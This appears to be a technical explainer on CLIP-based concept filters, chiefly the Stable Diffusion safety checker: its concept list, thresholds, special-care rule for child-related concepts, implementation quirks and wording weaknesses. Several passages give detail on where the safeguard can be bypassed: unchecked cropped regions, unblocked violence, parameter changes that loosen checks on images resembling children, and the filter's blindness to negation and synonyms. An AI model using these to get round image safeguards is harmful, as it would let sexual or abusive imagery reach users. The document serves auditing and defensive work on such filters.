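# Cosine-similarity thresholds in CLIP embedding space as a content filter: how concept-based blocking works and where it misfires

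## How CLIP makes a concept filter possible

A concept filter is a program that blocks images resembling any of a list of forbidden ideas, each given as a word or short phrase such as "nudity". It converts an image into a list of numbers, compares them with the numbers stored for each phrase, and blocks the image if any similarity score is too high. A database of banned files, by contrast, detects only known pictures. The best-known concept filter is the safety checker that shipped with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in 2022.

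CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for text, that convert their inputs into vectors called embeddings. Both networks produce embeddings of the same length, 768 numbers in the version that the Stable Diffusion checker uses. An image's embedding and a text's embedding can therefore go into the same formula, even though pixels and letters have nothing in common as raw data.

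### How the training works

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP's training set from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first tried to train a network to predict each image's caption word for word. This was slow because the text people write alongside pictures varies so much, so they switched to the easier problem of matching each image in a set with its text.

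Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. The two networks embed all the images and texts, and the program computes the similarity of every image with every text. This gives more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. For each image, the softmax function turns its similarities with all the texts into probabilities, and the penalty is larger when the real caption gets a low probability. The same calculation is done for each text against all the images. Adjusting the networks to reduce the penalty raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the false ones.

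After enough training, a photograph of a beach lies close to its caption, "a day at the beach", and also to other phrases about beaches that were never paired with it. A concept filter relies on this generalization to new phrases. Its builder writes a phrase, and CLIP's text network converts it into a vector that should lie near pictures of the concept, including pictures created after training.

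The softmax in CLIP's training penalty depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 0.1 to every similarity in a batch would not change the penalty. CLIP therefore learns that one caption fits a picture better than another, but not how high a similarity has to be before the text is true of the picture. A filter needs such a threshold, so its builder has to find one by other means.

### Cosine similarity and the blocking rule

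The measure of closeness, in training and in the filter, is cosine similarity. It is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. In a simplified example with three numbers per vector instead of 768, the image is a = (2, 1, 2) and a forbidden concept is b = (1, 2, 2). Their dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Both vectors have length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling the image vector to (4, 2, 4) doubles both its length and the dot product, so the cosine, which depends only on direction, stays the same. A second concept, c = (2, −2, 1), has a dot product of 4 with the original image vector and a cosine of 4/9, or about 0.44.

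A stored text embedding such as b or c is a concept vector, and each one comes with a threshold. The filter blocks an image x if

cos(x, conceptᵢ) > thresholdᵢ for at least one i.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found this rule by reading the code of the Stable Diffusion checker, which has 17 such concepts, and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. Suppose the threshold is 0.92 for b and 0.40 for c. The filter then blocks the image because of c, even though the image is much closer to b. Each concept marks off a cap on the surface of a sphere, and the filter blocks any image that lands inside a cap. Adding a concept can therefore block more images, including harmless ones, but can never release one.

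Real images and texts have far lower similarities than those in this toy example. LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, treated a cosine of 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, as evidence that a caption fits its picture. Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's space (the modality gap), so even good matches score well below 1, and useful thresholds fall in a narrow range of low values.

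### Why the method was attractive

Before CLIP, image moderation mostly relied on networks trained on labelled pictures to recognize a fixed set of categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) makes the standard criticism that a detector trained on sexual images is useless for detecting self-harm or political extremism. With CLIP, a builder can add a category by embedding a single phrase that describes it, storing the vector and picking a threshold.

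Radford and colleagues had already shown that words alone could produce a working classifier. They embedded the names of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and assigned each picture to the closest name. The best CLIP model got 76.2% right, matching the original ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. They describe the text network as a generator of classifiers, since each text embedding serves as the weights of a linear classifier. The text network has to run only once per phrase. Each image then needs one pass through the image network and one dot product per concept. For 17 concepts with embeddings of 768 numbers, the dot products take about 13,000 multiplications.

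It is unclear how much labelling this saves. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled pictures per category an ordinary classifier would need, using the same CLIP embeddings, to match one made from words. Their estimates ranged from fewer than one to 184, with a median of 5.4. With plentiful labels, the ordinary classifier was usually 10 to 25 points better. CLIP's word-made classifiers were also weak on specialised or abstract tasks such as counting objects, so a filter whose concepts are matters of judgement may perform poorly too.

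But unsafe images are unusually hard to collect. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) material but left out the share of unsafe images that get through, partly because of the ethics of downloading and possessing such images. One of the three was a classifier trained on about 242,000 samples. Another, the Stable Diffusion checker, needed no training, which makes it appealing to a small team that needs a filter quickly.

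### Where the filters stand

A generator can run the comparison at several points, the earliest being when it receives the user's prompt. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe the usual design, which embeds the prompt with CLIP's text network, compares it with the embeddings of unsafe concepts, and refuses if any cosine exceeds the threshold. Because both vectors come from text, thresholds from an image filter do not carry over. Refusing at this point avoids the computation needed to generate the picture. But a prompt check can miss unsafe images, because even a benign prompt can produce explicit nudity, as Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*.

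The Stable Diffusion checker runs after generation. It embeds the finished image before the user sees it and returns a black picture if a concept matches. This tests what the generator made, whatever the prompt was, but every block discards a completed image.

Sakurai and colleagues run the check during image generation. The generator starts from noise and removes it in steps, and each step yields a rough estimate of the finished picture. Their method embeds that estimate and compares it with the concept vectors. If the cosine similarity exceeds 0.19, the method adjusts the numerical form of the prompt to lower it, then restarts from the same noise instead of blocking the image.

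Filters are also applied to training data, before any generator exists. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists removing potentially malicious content among the usual steps in preparing data for CLIP-style models. An early example is LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes two separate uses of cosine similarity in the collection. In one, LAION dropped every pair whose image and caption scored below 0.3, a threshold it chose after people checked how well the captions fitted the images. A concept filter does the opposite and blocks content whose similarity to a concept is high.

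LAION's check for sexual content was closer to a concept filter, though it had no fixed threshold. The program compared each image with a list of keywords, some harmless ("selfie", "landscape") and some not ("porn", "sex"), and found the two best matches. It tagged the image "NSFW" if both were sexual, "UNSURE" if one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. Every image has two best matches, even when no keyword fits it well, so the tag depends on which harmless keywords are on the list. A threshold rule avoids that dependence, but it needs a threshold for every concept.

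Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the caption threshold to 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages in the much larger *LAION-5B*, which still removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate images. They tagged potentially offensive images rather than removing them, and warned that automatic filters wrongly flag some images and miss others. Stable Diffusion was later trained on parts of LAION-5B, so CLIP screened both its training images and its output.

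### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless image that the filter blocks. A false negative is an unsafe image that it lets through. Schuhmann reports a hand check of 3,456 samples from LAION-400M that gives all the counts needed to work through the usual measures, with the NSFW tag in the role of a block:

| | Tagged as NSFW | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image | 4 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) |
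| Harmless image | 73 (false positives) | 3,371 (true negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the filter blocks: 73 out of 3,444, or 2.1%. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe images that it passes: 8 out of 12, or 67%. Precision is the share of blocked images that are in fact unsafe, 4 out of 77, or 5%. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter blocks, 4 out of 12, or 33%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the last two,

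F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and comes to 0.09 here. A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a filter cannot earn a high F1 by blocking everything or by blocking almost nothing.

Accuracy alone would have hidden all this, because unsafe images are rare in ordinary data and the harmless majority largely determines the score. The tagger was right on 97.7% of the samples, but a program that tags nothing would have been right on 99.7%.

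Precision and F1 also depend on the share of unsafe images in the test set. If half of the samples had been unsafe and both error rates had stayed the same, precision would have been 94% and F1 about 0.49. Two F1 scores are comparable only if their test sets have similar shares of unsafe images.

Schuhmann describes the tagging as cautious, accepting more false positives to miss less. It missed eight of the twelve NSFW images in the check, which counts against that description, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 14% to 61%. The published counts also do not show how the check treated the "UNSURE" tag. Schuhmann did not think the errors mattered much, since under 1% of the collection was NSFW. That view is defensible for a research dataset, but much harder to defend for a filter meant to keep a generator's NSFW images from children.

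### Who still uses CLIP-based filters

Fixed concept thresholds are now used mainly in research. Sakurai and colleagues' threshold of 0.19 dates from August 2026. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads to unsafe output, used four automatic judges to check 1.5 million web photographs. The judge labelled "SD", most likely the Stable Diffusion checker, flagged 1.18%, and the other three flagged between 0.94% and 3.38%. Zhang and colleagues treat comparing a prompt with one concept at a time as existing practice, and they want to replace it.

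Many of what people now call CLIP filters are trained heads, small classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input and are fitted to labelled examples. NVIDIA's data-preparation software, NeMo Curator, offers LAION's trained head for cleaning image collections and by default removes images that score above 0.5, according to the *NSFW Filter* page of its manual. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, kept only training images with a LAION score below 0.2. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark, includes one trained head for prompts and another for images.

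The 0.19 threshold of Sakurai and colleagues is a cosine similarity, while the 0.2 threshold in *Haste Makes Waste?* is a classifier's score between 0 and 1. Although the values are close, neither can be used to set the other.

Q16, an older filter that LAION-5B also used, falls between the two types. Like a concept filter, it compares an image with stored vectors by cosine similarity, but its vectors are learned from examples rather than taken from a word list. It then gives the image the label of the closest vector, without a threshold. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses Q16 as a second evaluator alongside NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts.

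## The Stable Diffusion safety checker, step by step

The checker consists of a short Python file and a much larger file of stored numbers, the checkpoint. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, maintains the Python file as part of diffusers, its library for running image generators. An early copy on Hugging Face is 84 lines long. The checkpoint holds CLIP's image network, 20 concept vectors and 20 thresholds. It does not need CLIP's text network, because the developers ran that in advance and saved the output.

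### From picture to embedding

Stable Diffusion produces a picture as an array of colour values between 0 and 1. Patrick Esser, one of the generator's developers, merged the checker into a script that multiplies these values by 255 and rounds them to whole numbers, as in an ordinary image file. A preprocessor then converts the picture to CLIP's input format.

The user haor uploaded a copy of the preprocessor's settings with another image model, Evt_V2. The preprocessor shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels, cuts out the central square of 224 by 224, and normalises each colour channel:

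normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

For red, the mean is about 0.481 and the standard deviation about 0.269, so a value of 1 becomes 1.93 and a value of 0 becomes −1.79. This gives the pixels roughly the same average and spread as the images in CLIP's training data.

A 512 by 512 picture, the size on which the developers trained the first public versions, keeps about 19% of its pixels and loses nothing at the edges. A 768 by 512 picture shrinks to 336 by 224, and the crop then removes 56 columns from each side, so the checker never receives a third of the picture. Anyone who applies the checker to wide or tall images has to check the cropped parts separately, for instance by running it on several overlapping squares.

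The 224-pixel square goes into ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP's image network. The developers had not documented which version they used, but Rando and colleagues found it in unmerged code changes. The network divides the square into 16 rows of 16 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It adds one more vector to represent the whole picture. Each of its 24 layers then updates every vector using information from all the others.

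The checker keeps only the whole-picture vector and multiplies it by a matrix that reduces it from 1,024 numbers to 768. This last step, the projection, puts the image in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. Because one vector represents the whole picture, the checker cannot locate the part that caused a match.

### The concepts and their thresholds

The program computes the image's cosine similarity with each of the 20 concept vectors, three for special-care concepts and 17 for blocked concepts. Two names in the code are misleading. The function `cosine_distance` returns the similarity, which rises as two vectors come closer together, and the list `concept_embeds_weights` holds the thresholds, which the program subtracts from the similarities.

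Rando and colleagues published the thresholds below. They matched 17 of the 20 phrases exactly and later corrected the other three using a list in one of LAION's code repositories.

| Role | Threshold | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.18 | sexual |
| Blocked | 0.19 | nude, naked, nsfw, porn, dick, vagina, explicit content, uncensored, fuck |
| Blocked | 0.20 | areola |
| Blocked | 0.21 | sex, 18+, nipples, visible nipples, naked breast |
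| Blocked | 0.22 | naked child |
| Special care | 0.19 | little girl |
| Special care | 0.20 | young girl |
| Special care | 0.22 | young child |

All 17 blocked concepts are sexual, and none concerns violence. The special-care concepts all describe children. Matching one does not block an image, so an ordinary school photograph can match "young girl" and still pass. LAION's list has five special-care concepts, but the checker uses only three, and Rando and colleagues could not establish why.

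A threshold of 0.18 corresponds to an angle of 79.6 degrees between image and concept, and one of 0.22 to 77.3 degrees. The lowest and highest thresholds are therefore little more than two degrees apart, and all of them are close to a right angle. "Naked child", the gravest concept on the list, has the highest threshold and so needs the highest similarity before it blocks. That does not necessarily make it the most lenient test, because images in general may score higher with one phrase than with another.

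The published thresholds have two decimals, while the program works to three. A threshold printed as 0.19 could be anything from 0.185 to 0.195 in the checkpoint. The filter would block an image with a similarity of 0.192 if the stored threshold were 0.190, but not if it were 0.194. Reviewers checking borderline images therefore have to read the thresholds from the checkpoint.

The program identifies a matched concept by its position in the list. The table published by Rando and colleagues is not a reliable guide to those positions, because it puts the phrases they had not matched exactly at the end. A developer's forum post, *Custom Safety checker class*, lists the 17 phrases with "naked child" in tenth place. It also has "naked breasts" where Rando and colleagues matched "naked breast" exactly, and CLIP gives the two phrases different vectors. Each phrase's position can be found by embedding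 the phrase with ViT-L/14's text network and looking for the stored vector that has a cosine similarity of 1 with the result.

### The verdict

For each concept, the program computes a margin:

margin = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

The checker rounds the margin to three decimals and counts a match if the result is above zero. The adjustment starts at 0. The checker tests the special-care concepts first and sets the adjustment to 0.01 if any of them matches. It then tests the 17 blocked concepts with the current adjustment and blocks the image if any of them matches.

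Suppose that an image has a cosine of 0.185 with "nude", that the stored threshold is exactly 0.19, and that the other 16 blocked concepts are too far away to matter. The image passes. Now suppose that it also has a cosine of 0.21 with "young girl", whose threshold is 0.20. That is a special-care match, and the same similarity to "nude" now blocks the image:

| | No special-care match | Special-care match |
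|---|---|---|
| Cosine with "nude" | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Threshold | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Adjustment | 0 | 0.010 |
| Margin | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| Verdict | passes | blocked |

Adding 0.01 to every margin has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01, a change of about 0.6 degrees in angle. An image with a cosine of 0.175 with "nude" would pass in both columns, however clearly it showed a child. The adjustment also ignores the strength of the match, so an image that barely matches one special-care concept gets the same 0.01 as an image that strongly matches all three. Rando and colleagues considered a two-stage check sensible but this version simplistic, which seems fair.

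The checker also doesn't add up near misses. An image that falls 0.001 short of all 17 thresholds passes, but one that exceeds a single threshold by 0.001 is blocked, even if it scores far below the other 16.

When an image fails, the program sets all its pixels to zero, which makes it black. It also logs a warning with a suggestion to try another prompt or seed (the number that determines the generator's starting noise). The function then returns the images with a list of true-or-false results. It does not return the margins it computed or the positions it recorded for the matched concepts.

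The user therefore gets no reason for a block. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, describes getting a black image while trying to generate dolphins. She could conclude only that the picture had come too close to at least one of 17 sexual terms. The explanation is briefly in memory while the function runs, and a developer can get it by editing the function to return its internal results.

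### Details that change the outcome

Because of the rounding, an image can slightly exceed a threshold and still pass. For example, if the cosine is 0.1904 and the threshold is 0.19, the margin of 0.0004 rounds to zero. The checker therefore blocks an image only if its similarity is at least about 0.0005 above the stored threshold. Few images fall within this margin, but the rounding matters to anyone trying to reproduce the checker's results exactly.

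The order of the special-care concepts can also affect how many of them match, because once one matches, the 0.01 adjustment applies to those that come after it. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.205 with a concept whose threshold is 0.20, and 0.215 with a concept whose threshold is 0.22. If the 0.20 concept comes first, it matches, and the adjustment raises the other margin from −0.005 to 0.005, so the program records two matches. If the 0.22 concept comes first, it fails before there is any adjustment, and the program records only one match.

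The order can affect which matches are recorded, but it cannot change whether the image is blocked. The adjustment takes effect only after a special-care concept has exceeded its full threshold, and any concept that does so gives all 17 blocked concepts the same 0.01 adjustment. If a researcher used the record to count how often a generator's output resembled "young child", the count would depend partly on the phrase's position in the list.

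A more serious problem occurs when someone changes the starting value of the adjustment. A comment in the code recommends raising it to make the filter stronger, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* advertised that users could easily adjust the checker's parameters. But a special-care match replaces the starting value with 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. Suppose a developer raises the starting value to 0.03. An image with a cosine of 0.17 with "nude" then gets a margin of 0.01, and the program blocks it. If the same image also matches "young girl", the adjustment drops to 0.01, the margin becomes −0.01, and the image passes. Any starting value above 0.01 therefore makes the filter more lenient towards images that resemble children, which is the opposite of the rule's purpose. Adding 0.01 to the starting value would fix this.

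Lowering the starting value has a different side effect. A modified copy on Hugging Face starts at −0.008 to reduce the number of blocks. This raises the effective threshold for "nude" to 0.198 for most images, but it is still 0.18 after a special-care match, so the gap between the two grows from 0.010 to 0.018. The developer may have wanted that, but the −0.008 also applies to the special-care concepts, so fewer images trigger the stricter check. A hosted version by littletry, in *nsfw-filter-custom*, avoids this with a separate setting that relaxes the ordinary check without changing special-care detection.

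The checker can also fail without any error message. When the program starts, it fills the concept vectors and thresholds with ones as placeholders, then loads the real values from the checkpoint. If the real values fail to load, every threshold stays at 1. No cosine can be higher than 1, so no concept ever matches and every image passes. This could easily happen in a customised version. *Custom Safety checker class*, a request for help, describes a modified checker whose image network did not seem to load its trained weights. A line of code that stops the program if any threshold equals 1 would catch the failure.

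### Other versions of the rule

The diffusers file contains a second implementation of the checker, for ONNX, a format that lets other software run a neural network. In a copy on Hugging Face, this version tests all three special-care concepts together and adds 0.01 to the 17 blocked margins if any of the three matches. It doesn't round the margins, because the lines that would do so are disabled.

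Bumblebee, a library for running neural networks in the programming language Elixir, has a port of the checker that works the same way. Neither version has the order effect, so their special-care results are easier to interpret.

Bumblebee and the ONNX version can still give different results from the standard version because of the rounding. An image with a cosine of 0.1904 with "nude" passes the standard check, but the other two block it. Rounding can also matter at the special-care stage, where a match adds 0.01 to every concept score. A cosine of 0.2004 with "young girl" rounds to no match in the standard version but counts as a match in the other two, and the added 0.01 is enough to block an image whose cosine with "nude" is only 0.185.

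In the ONNX version, the starting value of the adjustment affects only the special-care test. The same comment recommends raising it for a stronger filter, but doing so doesn't change the 17 blocked margins unless it causes a special-care match. The modified copy that starts at −0.008 uses −0.01 in its ONNX version, presumably to relax the filter there as well, but this only makes special-care matches rarer and leaves the ordinary thresholds unchanged. The file therefore contains two filters with different effective thresholds for "nude", 0.19 in the ONNX version and 0.198 in the other. Studies that report results from "the Stable Diffusion safety checker" should state which implementation they used and whether the starting value had been changed.

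Rando and colleagues describe the special-care rule correctly in their main text, but their pseudocode reverses it. The pseudocode sets the adjustment to 0 when a special-care concept matches and to 0.01 when none does, so a filter built from it would be stricter with pictures of adults than with pictures of children.

Swapping the two numbers would not fully fix the pseudocode. It resets the adjustment for each special-care concept, so only the last of the three determines the final value, whereas the real code keeps the adjustment after any match. The pseudocode also compares the special-care similarities with the blocked concepts' thresholds, although the checkpoint has a separate list of thresholds for special-care concepts. Anyone reimplementing the checker should work from the diffusers file.

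### A late addition

Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion only to researchers. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of 10 August 2022 called this the first stage of the release and said a public version would follow soon. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had the code and that it lacked the filters of OpenAI's rival generator, DALL-E 2.

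The developers knew that the generator needed a safeguard of this kind. The *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, from CompVis, the university research group behind the generator, warns that the training data contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without additional safety mechanisms. Rando and colleagues found that the checker was added three days before the public release on 22 August. Researchers, who had received the model twelve days before that release, had therefore worked without the checker for most of that time.

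The change that Esser merged shows signs of haste. After the check, the script rearranges the image data before saving it, and the new code swapped height and width, so it would have saved every picture on its side and mirrored. Saving a single recognisable picture would have revealed the mistake. The checker's results were unaffected because it received the pictures the right way round.

The checker's code uses only the 20 similarities and their thresholds, although Stability AI's release post described the checker as a classifier that "understands concepts and other factors in generations". The post did not list the concepts or give any error rates, and the checker still had no model card (the standard description of a model's purpose, data and limits) in September 2022. The checkpoint contained the concept vectors but not the phrases behind them, so Rando and colleagues had to recover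 the phrases by embedding candidate words and comparing the results with the vectors.

Documentation came later and was thin. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert added a paragraph to the generator's model card. It says that the developers hid the concepts on purpose, to make reverse-engineering less likely, and that each concept has a "hand-engineered weight". It also wrongly says that the checker compares the "class probability" of harmful concepts; the program never computes a probability. In the discussion below the change, a user asked for at least a broad hint of what the filter detects besides nudity. The accurate answer would have been that it detects only sexual content.

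CompVis eventually published a *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, but the entries for training data, test data, metrics and results all read "More information needed". The card says the checker is meant for use with diffusers rather than transformers, another Hugging Face library, but its sample code imports the checker from transformers.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion did not include the checker by default. The forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* explains that version 2.1's configuration does not specify one, so users have to load the old checker themselves. According to another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, the diffusers software for SDXL, a larger successor, does not include it either. A developer who switched from version 1.5 to one of these models and kept the default settings would have lost the filter.

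## Choosing and wording the concepts

People write content policies for other people, with definitions, exceptions and catch-all clauses. A concept filter can use only a list of short phrases, so whoever builds the filter has to turn the policy into that form and loses parts of it.

### From policy to phrases

OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL·E banned 11 categories of images, including hate and spam. Qu, Shen and colleagues turned the policy into search terms to collect pictures for testing safety classifiers (*UnsafeBench*, 2024). They split each definition into keywords and asked a language model, Vicuna-33b, for ten specific examples per category, which gave 158 keywords. They then searched LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, for the pictures that best fitted each keyword. Three of the researchers judged whether the pictures broke the policy.

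A filter builder would write much the same list, so the search results give a rough idea of how well phrases can stand in for a policy. Of the 10,146 images that the annotators could classify, 40% were unsafe, but the share differed widely between categories:

| Category | Examples of keywords | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | erotic content, suggestive poses | 65% |
| Political | rallies, political flags | 59% |
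| Illegal activity | arson, credit card fraud | 52% |
| Shocking | gore and mutilation, disturbing injuries | 52% |
| Violence | knife attacks, war and combat scenes | 42% |
| Spam | online casino, pop-up ads | 40% |
| Health | vaccination, hygiene | 36% |
| Deception | moon landing hoax, flat earth theory | 35% |
| Harassment | cyberbullying, being stalked | 22% |
| Self-harm | eating disorders, nail-biting | 19% |
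| Hate | swastika, Celtic cross | 16% |

The shares are approximate because the annotators put each unsafe image in the category that fitted it best, which was not necessarily the category of the keyword used to find it.

Nudity is visible, and the sexual keywords found mostly unsafe pictures. The hate keywords did worst. The definition of hate covers hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, comparisons of groups with animals, and any other promotion of hate based on identity, but the keywords mainly name symbols. Some of these are ambiguous. "Celtic cross" also fits an Irish gravestone, and "skull and crossbones" fits a pirate flag. The language model also applied the policy too broadly by listing nail-biting as self-harm. A bad keyword that would waste an annotator's time in a search blocks harmless pictures when used in a filter.

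The Stable Diffusion list covers only sexual concepts. Rando and colleagues prompted the generator for images of a person being killed, with blood coming out of the mouth, and then of a child being killed in the same way. The checker did not block the images. Its special-care rule had no effect because it tightens the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts, and the images resembled none of them.

A concept vector also matches things close to it in meaning, so a list need not include everything, but it still has to include a lot. *Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, is a prompt filter that adds a trained layer to CLIP's text network and compares each prompt with 578 concepts. On one set of prompts, it correctly classified 79% as safe or unsafe with the full list, 60% with half of it and 55% with a tenth.

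Without the trained layer, CLIP was much worse at recognising a concept expressed in other words. Liu and colleagues measured how often an unsafe prompt scored higher than a safe one, where guessing would give 50%. With plain CLIP similarity, the rate was 70% when the unsafe prompts used the listed concept and 59% when they used a synonym. These tests compared text with text, so an image filter could do better or worse. Still, a builder who lists one word can't assume CLIP will cover its synonyms.

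### Single words and longer phrases

Most of the phrases in the Stable Diffusion checker are single words, and single words are often ambiguous. Radford and colleagues found this problem when they built classifiers from category names. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a dog, but CLIP's text network receives only the word, without that context. They got better results with "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet", and recommend "A photo of a {label}" as a general default. Using such templates and averaging several wordings raised accuracy by an average of almost five percentage points across 36 datasets.

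"Dick", one of the 17 concepts, is also a man's name. "Nsfw", "18+", "uncensored" and "explicit content" are labels that people attach to pictures and do not describe anything visible, so their vectors depend on which pictures they accompanied on the web. "Explicit content", for example, is part of the parental warning printed on album covers. Phrases that describe what a picture shows would make the filter's mistakes easier to predict.

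Adding detail to a phrase may not make CLIP match it more precisely, even though a human reader would apply "a man attacking someone with a knife" to far fewer pictures than "a knife". In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) took a short, correct description of a photograph and added one plausible but wrong detail, for example changing "a dog" to "a dog on a skateboard" when the picture had no skateboard. The longer text should score lower, but in 509 hand-checked comparisons it did so only 34% of the time, and only 28% when the wrong detail was a relation between two things.

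A photograph of a cook could therefore score higher with the phrase about the attack than with "a knife", since the photograph shows both a man and a knife. An image can score high without matching every word in a phrase. This may be why "naked child" has the highest threshold in the Stable Diffusion checker, since an ordinary picture of a child already fits half of the phrase.

Kargi and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model than the checker does, and they made the test hard by choosing wrong details that suited the scene. But the harmless images that a filter blocks by mistake also nearly match its concepts. When they retrained CLIP to tell correct details from wrong ones, the shorter text scored higher 76% of the time, so the weakness comes at least partly from the training.

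### Several wordings of one concept

The exact wording of a concept matters more than it should. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 search queries on about a million video frames with seven CLIP-type models, then repeated the searches with slightly altered queries. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results drastically, and even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed some of them. The study measured rankings rather than thresholds, but a filter uses the same similarities, so a builder should try several wordings of each concept on real images before choosing one.

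A filter can use several wordings in two ways, which block different images. It can store each wording as a separate concept and block an image if any of them matches, as the Stable Diffusion checker does with "nude" and "naked". Or it can average the wordings' vectors into one, as Radford and colleagues did for their classifiers.

Suppose two wordings have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The average of their two unit vectors has a length of √((1 + 0.8)/2), or about 0.949. An image's cosine with the averaged vector is then the mean of its two separate cosines divided by 0.949. With a threshold of 0.19 throughout:

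| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Separate concepts | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.200 | 0.140 | blocked | 0.179, passes |
| Image B | 0.185 | 0.185 | passes | 0.195, blocked |

Averaging lets through image A, which resembles only one of the wordings, and blocks image B, which is close to both. The filter therefore depends less on the quirks of a single phrase. Averaging also raises scores slightly, because every image's score is divided by 0.949, so the old threshold no longer fits.

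Averaging suits wordings that mean the same thing. It would be a mistake to average "stabbing" and "shooting", since few pictures show both.

### Word order and negation

Many rules depend on who does what to whom, which CLIP is bad at distinguishing. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) confirms earlier findings that an image's cosine similarities do not reliably distinguish "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "an orange triangle and a blue square". The image is close to both captions because both contain words that match it.

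*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) traces part of the problem to CLIP's text embeddings. They keep 94% of the information about colours found in a plain count of each caption's words, but only 19% of the information about spatial relations such as "left of". When two captions contain the same words with the roles swapped, a classifier trained on the embeddings tells them apart 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. A filter would therefore have trouble distinguishing "a policeman hitting a protester" from "a protester hitting a policeman".

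*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that retraining CLIP produced a gain of 21.9% over the original on a test of word order. But the retrained model produces different vectors, so a builder who switched to it would have to recompute the concept vectors and find new thresholds.

Negation is a worse problem, because "not" has little effect on how CLIP embeds a phrase. If a builder writes a policy exception into a phrase, as in "nudity, but not in a medical setting", the word "medical" will probably move the phrase closer to medical pictures.

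In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked CLIP to pick the correct description of a picture from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct option said what the picture included, but only 3% when it said what the picture did not include. Most of the models tested often chose a sentence that wrongly denied something in the picture, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a photograph of a dog. A model that ignores "not" gives such a sentence a high score because it names an object that is there. Larger CLIP models did no better.

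The training data explains much of CLIP's trouble with negation. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that at most 0.7% of captions in such data contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) finds that those captions often do not fit their pictures. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) adds that CLIP's training seldom puts captions like "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" in the same batch. Without such pairs, the network can match captions to images well by their nouns.

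The intermediate layers of CLIP's text network do encode the "not". Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these layers, and it distinguished negated captions from ordinary ones at least 99% of the time. They then shifted the text network's internal vectors in the direction the classifier had found. This raised the share of searches with a correct top result from 45% to 54%, without retraining CLIP.

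Xiao and colleagues use an add-on that estimates the negated concept and subtracts the image's similarity to it. The add-on scored 97% on the type of caption it was trained on, but only 35% on multiple-choice questions about other photographs. For a filter, it is simpler to keep exceptions out of the phrases and store "a medical examination" as a separate, harmless concept.

### Concepts that depend on context

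No wording works for some categories, because the image alone is not enough to tell whether it belongs. The same photograph of an astronaut on the Moon can appear in a science lesson or in a post claiming that the landing was a hoax. Whether a picture of a classmate is harassment depends on who sends it to whom. A swastika can appear in a history book, on a Hindu temple or on a neo-Nazi's arm, and even a concept vector that detected swastikas perfectly would match all three.

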